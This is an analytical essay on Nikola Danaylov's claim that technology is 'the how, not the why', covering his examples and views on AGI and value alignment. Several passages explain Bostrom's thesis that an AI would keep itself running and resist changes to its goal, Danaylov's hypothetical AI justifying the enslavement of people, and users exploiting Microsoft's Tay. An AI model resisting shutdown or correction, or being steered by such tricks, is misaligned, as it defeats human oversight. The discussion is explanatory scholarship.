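# Nikola Danaylov's claim that technology is "the how, not the why"

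## Danaylov and his claim that technology is the how, not the why

Nikola Danaylov is a Bulgarian-born Canadian writer, speaker and interviewer who runs the blog Singularity Weblog and the podcast Singularity.FM. Both cover artificial intelligence and the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. His motto, which appears at the bottom of his website, is that technology is the how, not the why or what. By "how" he means the ways people get things done, by "why" the purposes and values they act for, and by "what" the thing they want. He concludes that how AI turns out will depend on ethical and political choices, which better engineering cannot make.

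### From enthusiast to critic

Danaylov moved to Canada in 1998 and took a degree in political science, philosophy and economics at the University of Toronto, then a master's in political science at York University, according to the notes to *#131 Nikola Danaylov*, a 2019 episode of Ricardo Lopes's podcast The Dissenter. His master's thesis was about drone warfare, then new in Iraq and Afghanistan. In Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story*, a 2026 interview, he recalled that the popular thesis in his field at the time was Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations". Danaylov argued instead that the new development was machines making increasingly automated decisions about who would live or die.

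Danaylov graduated during the 2008 financial crisis, stopped counting his job applications at 300, and got one interview. So he taught himself HTML, built a website, and around 2009 had the idea for a podcast. He has since recorded more than 300 interviews. He wrote under the name Socrates, a nickname from his compulsory service in the Bulgarian army, where other soldiers used it to insult him for asking too many questions.

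Ray Kurzweil's forecast *The Singularity Is Near* and Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* drew Danaylov to the subject around 2006. By his own account he was a total fan for some years, and his writing from that period shows it. In *A Transhumanist Manifesto*, Danaylov (2010) described intelligence as a prisoner of biology. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits, including death.) A month later, in *Why I Am an Optimist*, Danaylov (2011) credited science with changing the world and expected it to help people transcend biology and maybe live forever. But he also wrote there that exponentially growing power brings an equally growing responsibility, an idea he never dropped.

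Danaylov partly credits his change of mind to the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, who advised him in an interview more than a decade ago to treat the singularity as one camera lens among several and to take it off now and then. By November 2015 he was attacking Singularity University, the Silicon Valley school whose graduate program he had completed in 2011. Danaylov (2015), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, summed up its business model as creating scarcity to sell abundance. Danaylov (2024), in *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas*, recalled starting with the dilemma of whether trading biology for technology would make people lose something precious. Within months he had settled it and written the manifesto, but fifteen years later he was back with the dilemma. He now finds manifestos often naive and dangerously utopian, though he still calls himself a huge fan and user of technology.

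### How old the slogan is

Danaylov developed the claim in stages. The oldest part is the image of technology as a magnifying mirror, which Danaylov (2012), in *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot*, reported having just shared on a radio show for the first time. The phrase "technology is not enough" came later, and he called it his thesis in a post of 2 September 2016. Three weeks after that post, Danaylov (2016), in *Technology is Not Enough*, announced an interview with that title, which also covered the mirror. He published an essay in October, writing as Socrates (2016). In *Technology is NOT Enough!*, he compared faith in science and technology to faith in being saved by Jesus, and pointed out that 800 million people were starving in a world that already had the means to feed them. He did not yet use the words "how" and "why".

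Danaylov was using the phrase by March 2018. *London Futurists Hangout On Air* (Danaylov, 2018) announced an online debate about whether science and technology will save the world. In the blog's archive, that post ends with a list of related articles, including one titled "Technology is the How, not the Why or What". The earliest dated text that explains the idea is *Technology is a Magnifying Mirror, Not a Crystal Ball* (Danaylov, 2019), from September 2019, where he introduced the line with "as I've said many times before". He repeated it in a book chapter and a talk in 2021.

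The essay that now carries the slogan is *Get Your Why before AI* (Danaylov, 2024), on a page dated May 2024. The page is probably a revision, since an article with nearly the same title existed six years earlier. The essay hardly mentions AI outside its title and last line, which fits a claim that Danaylov had formed about technology in general, well before chatbots became everyday tools, and then applied to AI. In the Philosophy Portal interview, which Singularity Weblog had indexed by 10 July 2026, he called the slogan his motto and said that the distinction between means and ends had concerned him from the beginning.

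### The argument

Danaylov usually starts from the etymology of "technology", which comes from the Greek *techne* and *logos*. He translates *techne* as art, skill or craft, or the means by which a thing is gained, and *logos* as word or expression, so that technology is literally discourse about the way things are gained. He infers that technology is a means and never an end in itself, because it concerns how people do things and leaves open what they should do and why.

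Danaylov argues that people with the best possible how and a bad why will do more damage than good, so better technology cannot guarantee better lives. In *Chapter 9*, "The Technology Story", of his *ReWriting the Human Story*, Danaylov (2021) calls technology necessary but not sufficient. He says we also need wisdom, by which he means the ability to tell what we should and should not want, while intelligence helps us get what we want. In *Technology Reveals Who We Are, Not The Future*, Danaylov (2021) closes a talk to a corporate client by telling the audience to start with why, adding that "the why is ethics", and leaving technology for later.

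Danaylov's image of technology as a magnifying mirror explains how a bad "why" can do so much damage. The distinction between means and ends does not explain this, since a tool in foolish hands might simply be useless. On his account, technology reflects the engineers, designers, entrepreneurs and users who make and use it, along with their hopes, ignorance and prejudices, and it enlarges what it reflects. Its consequences therefore always exceed what people foresaw, and a small fault in its makers can become a large one in the world.

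Danaylov contrasts the mirror with the crystal ball, the popular idea that new technology lets us see the future. He thinks this idea is dangerous because it encourages technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and determines how society develops. People who hold that view try to fix only the technology, which he compares to polishing a mirror because you dislike your reflection.

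### What the Greek roots can prove

The etymology of "technology" gives Danaylov's claim little support. A word's origin records how earlier speakers used it, and the thing it names may have changed since. "December" comes from the Latin for ten but is now the twelfth month. Danaylov's own translation also fits his conclusion only loosely. Discourse about means is a body of knowledge, and in early English "technology" did mean a treatise on the crafts. He moves from the discourse to the means themselves with the phrase "in other words", and his conclusion rests mostly on that step.

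Ancient Greek philosophy does not entirely support Danaylov's claim either. Moradi notes in *Technology & Transformation* that ancient philosophers understood *techne* above all as a kind of knowledge, which Plato tied closely to *episteme*, his word for knowledge proper. Knowing how to practice a craft included knowing at least its immediate purpose. Aristotle opens the *Nicomachean Ethics* by remarking that every craft aims at some good, as medicine aims at health and shipbuilding at a ship. Someone who could alter bodies at will but had no idea what health was would not have the craft of medicine.

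Yet the same pages of Aristotle support Danaylov better than the dictionary does. Aristotle ranks the crafts by their purposes: bridle-making serves riding, riding serves the general, and politics stands above them all because it decides what the rest are for. Danaylov made a similar point to Philosophy Portal when he said that the most important choices about technology are ethical and therefore political. The etymology can show that his reading of the word is old and reasonable, but it can't establish his claim.

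### Three claims in one slogan

Danaylov uses the slogan to claim that technology does not determine ends, that people should choose their ends before their means, and that ethical questions matter more than technical ones. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Technology does not logically determine ends. A description of how things are cannot by itself establish how they ought to be, a point usually credited to David Hume that Danaylov touches on in the 2026 interview. For example, a drone's specifications do not determine whether anyone should fly it. Whether technology causes people to adopt particular ends is much less clear, and Danaylov's own writing counts against him. He calls Facebook addictive, warns that people can become dependent on technology as on a crutch, and complains in the 2024 essay that technology "has become an end in itself". His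 description of technology as a mirror has also changed. In 2019 he wrote that technology has no essence of its own and merely reflects ours, but in the 2021 chapter he wrote that it magnifies things and so brings "its own biases", which means that it adds something to what it reflects.

Wolcher (2004) takes this much further in *The End of Technology*, a polemic in a law journal. Wolcher argues that modern technology is essentially a way of thinking, "an entire orientation to life", rather than a collection of instruments. In this orientation, people treat nature as a warehouse and each other as human resources, and judge everything by what it adds to productivity. If that is right, modern tools come with an end. Danaylov's attacks on the worship of technology are close to this view, but he regards the worship as a lapse from what technology properly is, while Wolcher regards the orientation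 as what modern technology is. The slogan holds up better as a rule than as a description. People should not let technology set their ends, and the rule is worth stating because they often do.

The advice to choose ends first has exceptions, including two of Danaylov's own examples. Asked why he blogged as Socrates, he admitted that the how had come first and the why afterwards, "one of the few exceptions in my life". In a July 2021 talk, he also praised Fujifilm for surviving the end of photographic film, which it did partly by finding new uses in cosmetics and electronics for 20,000 chemical compounds it had collected over decades of work on color film. Fujifilm had the compounds before it knew of these uses. People often learn what they want by discovering what they can do, and a strict rule of choosing ends first would have kept Fujifilm from finding its new businesses. A milder version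 of the advice avoids this problem. In 2026 Danaylov asked people to consider ethical and political effects by design, from the outset, instead of addressing them after the technology exists. An inventor can do that without knowing in advance everything the invention is for.

Nothing so far shows that ethical questions matter more than technical ones. Technology is necessary but not sufficient, and the same is true of good purposes, since feeding people also takes farms and roads. Which of the two deserves more attention depends on which is lacking. On Danaylov's figures, hunger does not persist for lack of technology. It may not persist for lack of purpose either, since hardly anyone defends starvation. The problem seems to be a lack of politics able to act on a purpose that people already share. With Covid-19, the purpose was plain from the start but there was no vaccine, and Danaylov himself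 counts the vaccine's arrival within ten months among the achievements of technology. So he overreached at the engineering conferences of the early 2010s, where, as he told Philosophy Portal, he used to insist that only engineers cared about technical details and that the details were ultimately not important. He is more careful when he says that the ethical stakes rise with the power of a technology. The stakes would be very high for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, but whether a purpose or a method was lacking would still be an open question.

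### Story as a technology

Danaylov's own 2021 chapter is the hardest text to reconcile with the slogan. After giving the Greek roots of "technology", he cites two modern definitions. The writer Kevin Kelly defines technology as anything useful invented by a mind, and the literary scholar Angus Fletcher defines it as any human-made thing that helps to solve a problem. Danaylov combines them to define technology as anything useful, invented by the human mind, that helps us solve a problem. This includes immaterial things such as software and story. By story he means the framework from which people learn what facts mean and what is worth wanting, which he also calls context in later talks. He ends by calling story the most successful technology, because a civilization could do without the wheel or even money but not without story.

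Danaylov also thinks that only story can answer people's questions about who they are, why they are here and what the purpose of life is. Those are questions about why, so if story is a technology, at least one technology supplies a why. But earlier in the same chapter he wrote that technology does not tell us why we should live. The two claims cannot both be true of technology in the same sense.

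The chapter's distinction between outward and inward technology offers a reply, although Danaylov does not use it for that purpose. Outward technology solves the problems of being human in a non-human world, such as thirst, hunger, cold and danger. Inward technology solves the problem of simply being human, and story is its main example. If the slogan refers only to outward technology, the contradiction disappears, because ploughs, engines and processors are the how and the why comes from story. This reading also fits ordinary speech, where "tech" does not mean myths or novels.

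Danaylov treats story as the why itself. In *Content is NOT King, Context Is!*, a four-minute talk, Danaylov (2024) defined context as the reason a thing is valuable and then said that context is our story. This rules out a different defense, that a story is only a means of arriving at a purpose.

The distinction between outward and inward technology is the better reply, but it has problems. The argument from the Greek roots was about technology as a whole, so it cannot support a claim about only the outward kind. The narrower claim also risks being true by definition, because a technology counts as outward only if it serves survival and comfort, and such things do not give people a purpose. The distinction is also hard to apply. Danaylov classes money as a story, yet people use it to buy bread and heat their homes. A social network carries messages, which is outward work, but it also constantly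 shows its users what other people admire. A language model writes stories on request. Danaylov answers that AI, at least so far, has no context of its own and can only borrow ours, but this makes his slogan depend on a fact about machines that could change.

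## What he draws from California, Facebook, Tay and the Eastern Bloc

Danaylov argues for his slogan mostly by example, and he returns most often to four cases. He uses California to show that technology and money do not end poverty, and Facebook to show what happens when a company has a method before it has a purpose. He cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as evidence that machines reflect people, and his childhood in communist Bulgaria as evidence that technology does not decide how a society turns out.

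### California and the promise of abundance

Danaylov drove through California with his wife in 2016 and saw camps of homeless people on the way into Los Angeles. Danaylov (2019), in *Nikola Danaylov at Dark Futures*, contrasted this with *Abundance*, a 2012 bestseller by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler. In Danaylov's summary, they claim that humanity can solve its grand challenges with enough capital, enough technology and the right people, whom Diamandis calls technophilanthropists. California probably has more of all three than anywhere else, yet Danaylov found "shocking poverty" there. He said California is America's poorest state after accounting for the cost of living, with perhaps one in four people at or below the poverty line.

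Danaylov was right about California's poverty ranking, but his rate of one in four was too high. The Census Bureau's supplemental poverty measure, unlike the official one, adjusts for regional living costs and counts government benefits. By that measure, California averaged 18.2% over the three years before his talk, the highest of any state, according to CalMatters' *California still No. 1 in poverty* (2019). That is about 7 million people, while one in four would be 10 million.

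Danaylov (2021), in *Technology Reveals Who We Are, Not The Future*, repeated the figure of one in four when it was even further off. Inland News Today's *An in-depth look at California's poverty trends over time* (2026) reports a related state measure, by which poverty was 21.8% in 2011, 16.4% in 2019 and 10.5% in 2021. Temporary pandemic benefits explain much of the drop in 2021. By 2024 the rate was back at 17.4%, and without safety net programs it would have been 23.9%. These numbers support Danaylov's general position better than his own do. Between 2021 and 2024 California still had its technology, but poor households lost benefits and faced higher prices, and poverty rose by more than half.

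California has since dropped to second place. Santa Monica Daily Press' *California's Poverty Crisis* (2026) gives a supplemental poverty rate of 17.8%, behind Louisiana, and attributes it more to housing costs than to low wages. CalMatters (2024) reported that California's official rate in 2021–23 was 11.7%, close to the national 11.4%, while its supplemental rate was 15.4%. The apparent rise in the supplemental rate since then may not be real. The Census Bureau (2026) announced in July that it would reissue its supplemental estimates for 2019 to 2024 because of errors in the poverty thresholds.

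Diamandis claimed that people *can* solve these problems, and California's failure to solve them so far does not show that they can't. It would refute a claim that capital, technology and talent are sufficient to end poverty, but he did not make that claim. Danaylov went further in 2019, when he asked whether it was "a mere coincidence" that the state with the most billionaires and the most advanced technology was also the poorest. The link he suggested is hard to sustain, because Louisiana now ranks as the poorest state and has no Silicon Valley. Technology salaries may well push up rents in San Francisco, but partly because California has built too few homes.

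Danaylov then asks why Canada, with less advanced technology and fewer billionaires, has happier, healthier and longer-lived people. Here he switches from California to the United States. Life expectancy in 2019 was about 81 years in California, 79 in the country as a whole and 82 in Canada, so California was closer to Canada than to the national average. Canada also has plenty of technology. Its hospitals use much the same drugs and scanners as American ones, so the comparison supports the narrower point that countries with similar technology can get different results. He was about right that the US death rate from Covid-19 was two and a half times Canada's in mid-2021, although both countries were using the same vaccines. Public health insurance may explain some of the gap, but so may obesity, trust in government and many other factors, and a comparison of two countries can't separate their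 effects.

### Facebook and "magic, manic, monstrous"

Danaylov thinks many startups begin with a "how", a new technique they do not yet know how to use, and look for a way to make money from it after investors arrive. He calls this putting the cart before the horse. His examples are Google, which had its search algorithm, and Facebook, which he says had a site where students ranked pictures of their female classmates. That site was Facemash, which Mark Zuckerberg built at Harvard in 2003. Facebook itself opened the next year as a student directory, with an obvious use from the first day.

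He says Facebook was first magic, when it let everyone socialize with everyone else for free, then manic, when people noticed how addictive it was, and finally monstrous, after two scandals. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of up to 87 million users, and Facebook played a part in the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The sequence comes from the futurist Gerd Leonhard, whom Danaylov interviewed in October 2016 about Leonhard's new book, *Technology vs Humanity*. Leonhard (2021) recalled in *From Magic to Manic to Toxic* that the book's sixth chapter had the same title. Danaylov (2018), in *Magic, Manic and Monstrous*, credited Leonhard but called the last stage "monstrous" instead of "toxic".

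Danaylov has since turned the sequence into something close to a law. In 2019 and 2021 he said that most technologies since the industrial revolution either follow this path or are in danger of following it, because humanity is itself magic, manic and monstrous. His other main example is plastic, which manufacturers once sold as a miracle material. By his figures, the world now makes a million plastic bottles a minute and recycles at most 9% of them. Plastic fits the pattern well, but the phrase "in danger of" lets him count almost any invention, and anesthesia and eyeglasses have long been in use without becoming monstrous.

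The 2018 essay also gives evidence that Facebook's builders had a "why", though a bad one. Danaylov quotes Sean Parker, the company's first president, who said that they asked how to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible, and that they knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology. Newport, in *The Disturbing High Modernism of Silicon Valley*, quotes a 2016 memo by the Facebook executive Andrew Bosworth, who wrote that connecting more people was "*de facto* good" even if someone died in an attack planned with Facebook's tools. After the memo leaked, Bosworth said that he had written it to provoke debate and did not agree with it. Still, the memo closely matches Danaylov's warning about a means turning into an end.

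Danaylov's strongest charge is that Facebook "powered" a genocide in Myanmar, with 10,000 dead and a million refugees. The figures are reasonable. The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate in 2018, and more than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh in the year after August 2017, joining those who had fled earlier. "Powered" is too strong, because Myanmar's army did the killing. The mission described Facebook as a useful instrument for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. It could not tell how far posts had led to violence, so it asked for an independent study.

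Myanmar is a hard test for Danaylov's image of technology as a magnifying mirror. Hatred of the Rohingya was much older than Facebook, and the army ran its own covert propaganda on the site, so Facebook did partly reflect the people who used it. But its news feed is not a fair sample of what people write, because software predicts which posts each user will click on, comment on or share and puts those near the top. Angry posts attract more comments than mild ones, so more people see them, and people who want an audience learn to write angry posts.

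Amnesty International concluded in 2022 that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya. It cited an internal company document from 2019 that named virality, recommendations and ranking for engagement as a significant part of why hate speech flourished. It also cited a later case in which more than 70% of the views of a video featuring an anti-Rohingya monk came from Facebook suggesting it to people who had been watching something else. Both pieces of evidence date from after the massacres of 2017, so they can't establish how many people Facebook moved to violence, but they do show that the software pushed users toward material they had not looked for. Danaylov made a similar claim in 2018, when he wrote that Facebook "is programming us", which conflicts with the idea that technology is a mirror.

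### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016, as an experiment in conversation aimed at young Americans. Tay was meant to learn language from the people who talked to it. Danaylov says that it became racist and misogynistic within 12 hours and that Microsoft shut it down after 16, which matches press reports from the time. He concludes that the problem with AI is less the "A" than the "I", because "We are the I". He therefore thinks that people who warn of an existential threat from AI have misunderstood or misrepresented the issue.

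Users were partly responsible for Tay's offensive posts. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let anyone tell Tay to repeat a sentence. But Lee also apologized for a "critical oversight" in preparing for this kind of abuse, and Tay produced some offensive replies without being told to repeat anything. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism.

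Microsoft had run a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which some 40 million people used without a comparable disaster. That could mean users matter a great deal, as Danaylov thinks, although China's censored internet was an easier test. Either way, both the users and the design were at fault. The attackers wanted to make Tay say vile things, and Microsoft had given them an easy way to do it, in public and at scale. Tay also did not show who "we" are, because it reflected a few determined pranksters far more than the rest of its users.

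Tay also can't support Danaylov's conclusion about existential risk. It copied and recombined what people wrote and had no plans of its own, so its failure is weak evidence about machines that can pursue a goal over many steps.

### The Eastern Bloc and the inevitable future

Danaylov was 13 or 14 when communism collapsed in Bulgaria. He told Philosophy Portal that East and West had more or less the same technology, including trains, cars and spaceships, and that people had used it to build socialism, fascism and democracy. If such different societies can have the same technology, technology alone does not determine what kind of society people get. This is his main argument against technological determinism, and it works against the strict version of that view.

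Danaylov used to overstate how similar Eastern and Western technology was. The Soviet bloc fell well behind in computing and often copied Western designs. Bulgaria's Pravetz personal computers, for example, were close copies of the Apple II. In *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, Danaylov (2026) now concedes that East and West "built different machines on different budgets", but he replies that every kind of regime used steel mills, railways, radio and nuclear technology. Germany after 1945 is an even better example than Bulgaria, because one people with one industrial heritage became two very different states.

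Germany also complicates his conclusion that the big choices are ethical. East Germans got a dictatorship because the Soviet army occupied their half of the country, as it had occupied Bulgaria in 1944, not because they had worse values than West Germans. Danaylov can say that this difference in who held power is what he means by "political", but then his advice that people should improve themselves before they improve their technology misses much of the problem.

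The comparison is also compatible with weaker forms of determinism, in which technology can make some things easier everywhere without determining what any one country does with them. Radio carried both Hitler's speeches and Roosevelt's fireside chats, which had very different purposes, but in both countries it let a leader talk directly to millions of people in their homes.

Danaylov directs this argument at Ray Kurzweil, who divides the history of the universe into six epochs. They start with physics and chemistry, move through biology, brains and technology to a merger of human and machine intelligence, and end when intelligence fills the cosmos and the universe "wakes up". Computing power per dollar has grown exponentially for decades, and Danaylov accepts this. He objects that Kurzweil extends a trend in the price of computing into a destiny for the universe, with humanity as the chosen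 species and immortality as the reward. In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) calls this "creationism in scientific clothing". The label is unfair because Kurzweil's scheme has no creator, but the scheme is teleological, meaning that it treats history as heading for a fixed end.

Danaylov counters the idea of that end with the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's description of evolution as a branching bush with no top branch. He dismisses the usual reply, that evolution keeps converging on intelligence, as survivorship bias, the mistake of looking only at the winners. That is too quick a dismissal of convergence in general, because eyes evolved independently dozens of times and biologists reasonably take this as a sign that evolution favors them. But as far as anyone knows, an intelligence that builds computers has evolved only once, and one case can't show that evolution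 tends toward it.

The Eastern Bloc is weaker evidence against Kurzweil than Danaylov supposes. Kurzweil forecasts what machines will be able to do, and machines improved under fascism, communism and democracy alike. If anything, that fits his claim that progress in computing continues through wars and depressions. The example is much better evidence against the claim that technology's *effects* are inevitable.

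Danaylov's other argument is about how believing in inevitability affects people. In Bulgaria, his schoolbooks taught the victory of communism as official science, and anyone who resisted it became an obstacle to remove. He hears the same tone when people in Silicon Valley say that technological progress is unstoppable. He adds that they are not necessarily wrong just because Marx was, but he argues that such claims excuse builders from responsibility whether or not they come true: "You cannot be blamed for a train you cannot stop." He is right at least that inevitability would be a poor excuse. Even if someone were bound to build a given technology, its builders would still have chosen how to build it, when to release it and whom to protect from it.

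### Whether technology is neutral

Many philosophers and historians of technology would say Danaylov avoids determinism only by making technology too passive. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that machines can favor some people and some ways of living over others, whatever their users intend. The historian Melvin Kranzberg put the point in his first law, that technology is neither good nor bad, nor is it neutral. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek holds that technology mediates between people and the world, and so helps shape what they see and what they think they are responsible for. For instance, prenatal ultrasound makes expectant parents decide about conditions they would once have learned of only at birth.

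One of Winner's examples is the mechanical tomato harvester, which University of California researchers developed starting in the late 1940s. It cost more than $50,000 and made sense only on large farms. It also handled the fruit roughly, so plant breeders developed tougher tomatoes with less taste. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, even as output rose, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this. The researchers wanted to harvest tomatoes cheaply, but their machine also determined which growers could stay in business.

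Danaylov has conceded much of this. Besides the biases he had admitted in 2021, he granted in August 2026 that technology is "never neutral clay" and that machines "pushed back on their makers". But he insisted that "The decisive variable was never in the hardware", and repeated the slogan a paragraph later. He could argue that people chose what the harvester would cost and which farms it would suit, so its bias came from someone's purpose or from someone's failure to think about purpose.

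That defense is right that purposes come from people, but it does not help the small grower in 1965, who had no part in those choices and could not afford the machine that resulted. For him, the technology had already determined much of what he could do. The concession therefore leaves the slogan true in a weaker sense than Danaylov usually gives it. Technology does not create purposes, but it can impose some people's purposes on others and close off alternatives.

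The concession is a bigger problem for his advice to settle the ethics first and leave the technology for later, because engineers make many of the ethical choices while they work out the technical details. A smaller, cheaper harvester might have kept more farms in business, and a different ranking formula would have shown people in Myanmar different posts.

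## Whether the hard questions about AGI are ethical or technical

Danaylov expects the dangers of AI to come from people. In the July 2021 talk where he said "We are the I", he compared the artificial part of AI to the icing on a cake and placed the danger in the intelligence underneath, which he takes to be ours. He cited Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which people long ago handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, but other people with machines enslaved them. If that is the real threat, better engineering does little to reduce it, because a tyrant can use a reliable machine as effectively as anyone else.

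In "The AI Story", Chapter 11 of *ReWriting the Human Story*, Danaylov (2021) argued that an AI will take on the outlook of whoever builds it. An army's AI will probably sort people into allies and enemies, and a company's will treat them as customers and products. An open-source community might produce an AI that regards people as parents or friends, and an AI built in somebody's garage will reflect that person. He thought armies and companies were the most likely builders, given who was funding the work. He concluded that the most important thing people will do in creating AI is to tell its origin story, meaning how it came to exist, what it is for and where it belongs in the universe.

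In 2026 he told Philosophy Portal that AIs borrow this outlook, or context, from people through prompts and through training, which rewards some outputs and discourages others. He thinks humans will remain the smarter species as long as they control that context, and will be in trouble once they lose control of it.

Danaylov is broadly right about training. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing, then reward the answers they prefer. But a technology's origin determines less than he suggests. The US military built GPS, which now guides taxis and hikers. Models from rival companies also learn from much the same writing, so they reflect far more people than their makers. Developers have a lot of influence over what they add afterwards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should act and why,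 which is close to the origin story he asked for.

### A tool with its own story

In the talk, Danaylov called technology "merely a means-to-an-end, a tool". In the chapter, he worried that an AI might come to see itself as the pinnacle of evolution, the smartest species in the universe and ultimately God. He called this outlook "AI-ism", by analogy with humanism, and thought an AI might use it to justify enslaving and killing billions of people, much as people use a similar story about themselves to justify killing 73 billion animals a year. An AI that acted on its own view of its place in the world, against its owners' wishes, would be an agent rather than a tool like a hammer.

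Danaylov could reply that the AI's story would still be ours, since he traces the dangers of AI and of humanity to the same source. But knowing where an outlook came from does not give anyone control over it. Parents may teach a child their prejudices and find, twenty years later, that they cannot undo the teaching. Danaylov could also say that AI is only a tool for now, but then the slogan may stop being true of AI around the time AGI arrives, which is when he most wants to apply it.

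Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, see AI as continuous with earlier technologies but argue that its combination of intelligence and autonomy creates new problems. People can build a richer set of values into an AI than into a simple artifact, and an AI's greater freedom of action makes it harder to control. Danaylov's chapter is closer to this view than his slogan that technology is "the how, not the why" is.

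Danaylov later returned to the simpler picture. In *The AI Paradox*, written under his old pen name, Socrates (2026) said that computers are "silent on the why". He argued that an AI will explain how to build a bomb, "given the right jailbreak", but has no real answer when someone asks whether they should. The need for a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, weakens his example. People need one because developers have trained the model to refuse, and that refusal applies somebody's answer to the ethical question.

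### Cory's objection

Caitlin Cory handles communications for the Discovery Institute, a think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. In September 2021 she reviewed Danaylov's chapters on technology and AI for Mind Matters, under the title *Danaylov: Right on Technology, Wrong on AI*. She agreed that technology is a tool and praised his advice that people should work on improving themselves, but thought he expected far too much of AI. She quoted the computer scientist Michael I. Jordan, who said AI had reached human level in low-level pattern recognition but beyond that was only imitating human intelligence. She also cited doubts from the Google engineer François Chollet and the computer scientist Erik Larson. In her view AI lacked creativity, understanding and subjective experience, and its achievements were very narrow. She thought totalitarian leaders with AI were a much likelier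 danger than AI overlords, and gave China's surveillance of the Uyghurs as an example.

Her doubts about AI's abilities have not held up. As of December 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. It would be unfair to call this work narrow or mere imitation. Superintelligence is still a forecast, and whether any AI has experiences is an open question, but a program can break into a computer without having feelings. Her fear of totalitarian leaders does not depend on any of this, and it is close to the lesson Danaylov took from *Dune*.

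Cory also asked how humanity could get AI's origin story right when it can't get its own right. She was referring to the dispute over Darwinian evolution, but people disagree just as deeply about religion and politics. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) offers a good answer, which is that people do not have to agree on the story. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argues that even someone who had found the true morality could not persuade everyone else by evidence and reason alone. Building one moral doctrine into powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it. He looks instead for principles that people can accept for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. One person may support human rights because they believe life is sacred, and another because those rights have a good record of reducing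 harm. Similarly, a creationist and a biologist can agree that an AI should not enslave anyone.

Gabriel discusses two other ways to find fair principles. People could ask what rules they would choose for AI if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. He thinks they would probably choose safety, and perhaps human control and a share of the benefits for the worst off. They could also combine everyone's views through something like voting. He does not think any of these approaches is easy. Most people support rights against violence, for example, but fewer support rights to goods and services. He cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics principles that found wide agreement on words such as fairness but much less agreement on what those words meant. Companies had written the largest share of those documents, and Africa and South America had little part in them.

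Danaylov's own solution does worse by Gabriel's standard. He wants humanity and AI to embrace a "non-specieist" story in which no species ranks above another. Most people eat meat, and many believe that God gave humans a special place, so they would feel that story was being imposed on them. A short list of things no AI may do would have a better chance of wide support.

### Choosing aims and making a system hold them

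Gabriel divides alignment into two problems. The normative problem is to decide which aims or values an AI system should have, and the technical problem is to make the system hold them reliably. Danaylov's slogan fits the normative problem but has no obvious place for the technical one, which is about how to give a machine a purpose.

His recent essays leave the same gap. In *There Is No Formula*, Danaylov (2026) distinguishes complicated problems such as fusion and protein folding, which enough computing power and data will solve, from complex ones such as love, art and death, which people can only live through. In *The Hammer of AI*, Danaylov (2026) adds the Israeli-Palestinian conflict to the complex problems, writing that "There is no dataset for grief", and calls it a category error to treat such matters as computable. Choosing aims for AI clearly belongs with the complex problems. Making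 a system hold those aims is partly an engineering problem, because researchers can run experiments and measure progress, but they are trying to install a set of values.

Danaylov's complaint about engineers has some support. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a 2025 review, found that alignment research had concentrated on technical work and warned against neglecting the question of values. It also criticized the habit of separating the two, because this obscures how they interact.

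The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Danaylov that intelligence does not supply good ends. His paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on a beach or to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would make it better at the task without giving it a reason to care about anything else.

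The thesis is about what is possible, so it can't be used to predict which goals a real system will have. Bostrom also notes that the thesis doesn't make it easy to give a superintelligent system a goal that respects people. The technical problem becomes urgent when he adds the claim of instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to keep itself running, because it can't make them if someone turns it off. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips, so people might get only one chance to set the goal correctly.

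On this account, a machine could destroy people simply because they were in the way, without any story of its supremacy over them. Bostrom warns against assuming that machines will have human motives such as pride, and Danaylov's "AI-ism" makes roughly that assumption. Danaylov's picture has become more plausible since 2012, though, because today's language models learn from human writing and can pick up human attitudes from it, including attitudes about AI.

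Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, that the two alignment problems are independent. If they were, engineers could build a controllable machine first and leave the philosophy for later. His main example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This closely resembles utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total happiness. It fits less easily with the idea of rights, which forbid some actions however much good they would do. So the method engineers choose may limit the values they can give the system.

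Engineers also can't avoid choosing values by having the system learn them from human behavior. Someone must still decide whose behavior to use and whether to leave out cruel people. And people don't always act as they should, so even a perfect record of their behavior wouldn't settle which values the system ought to have.

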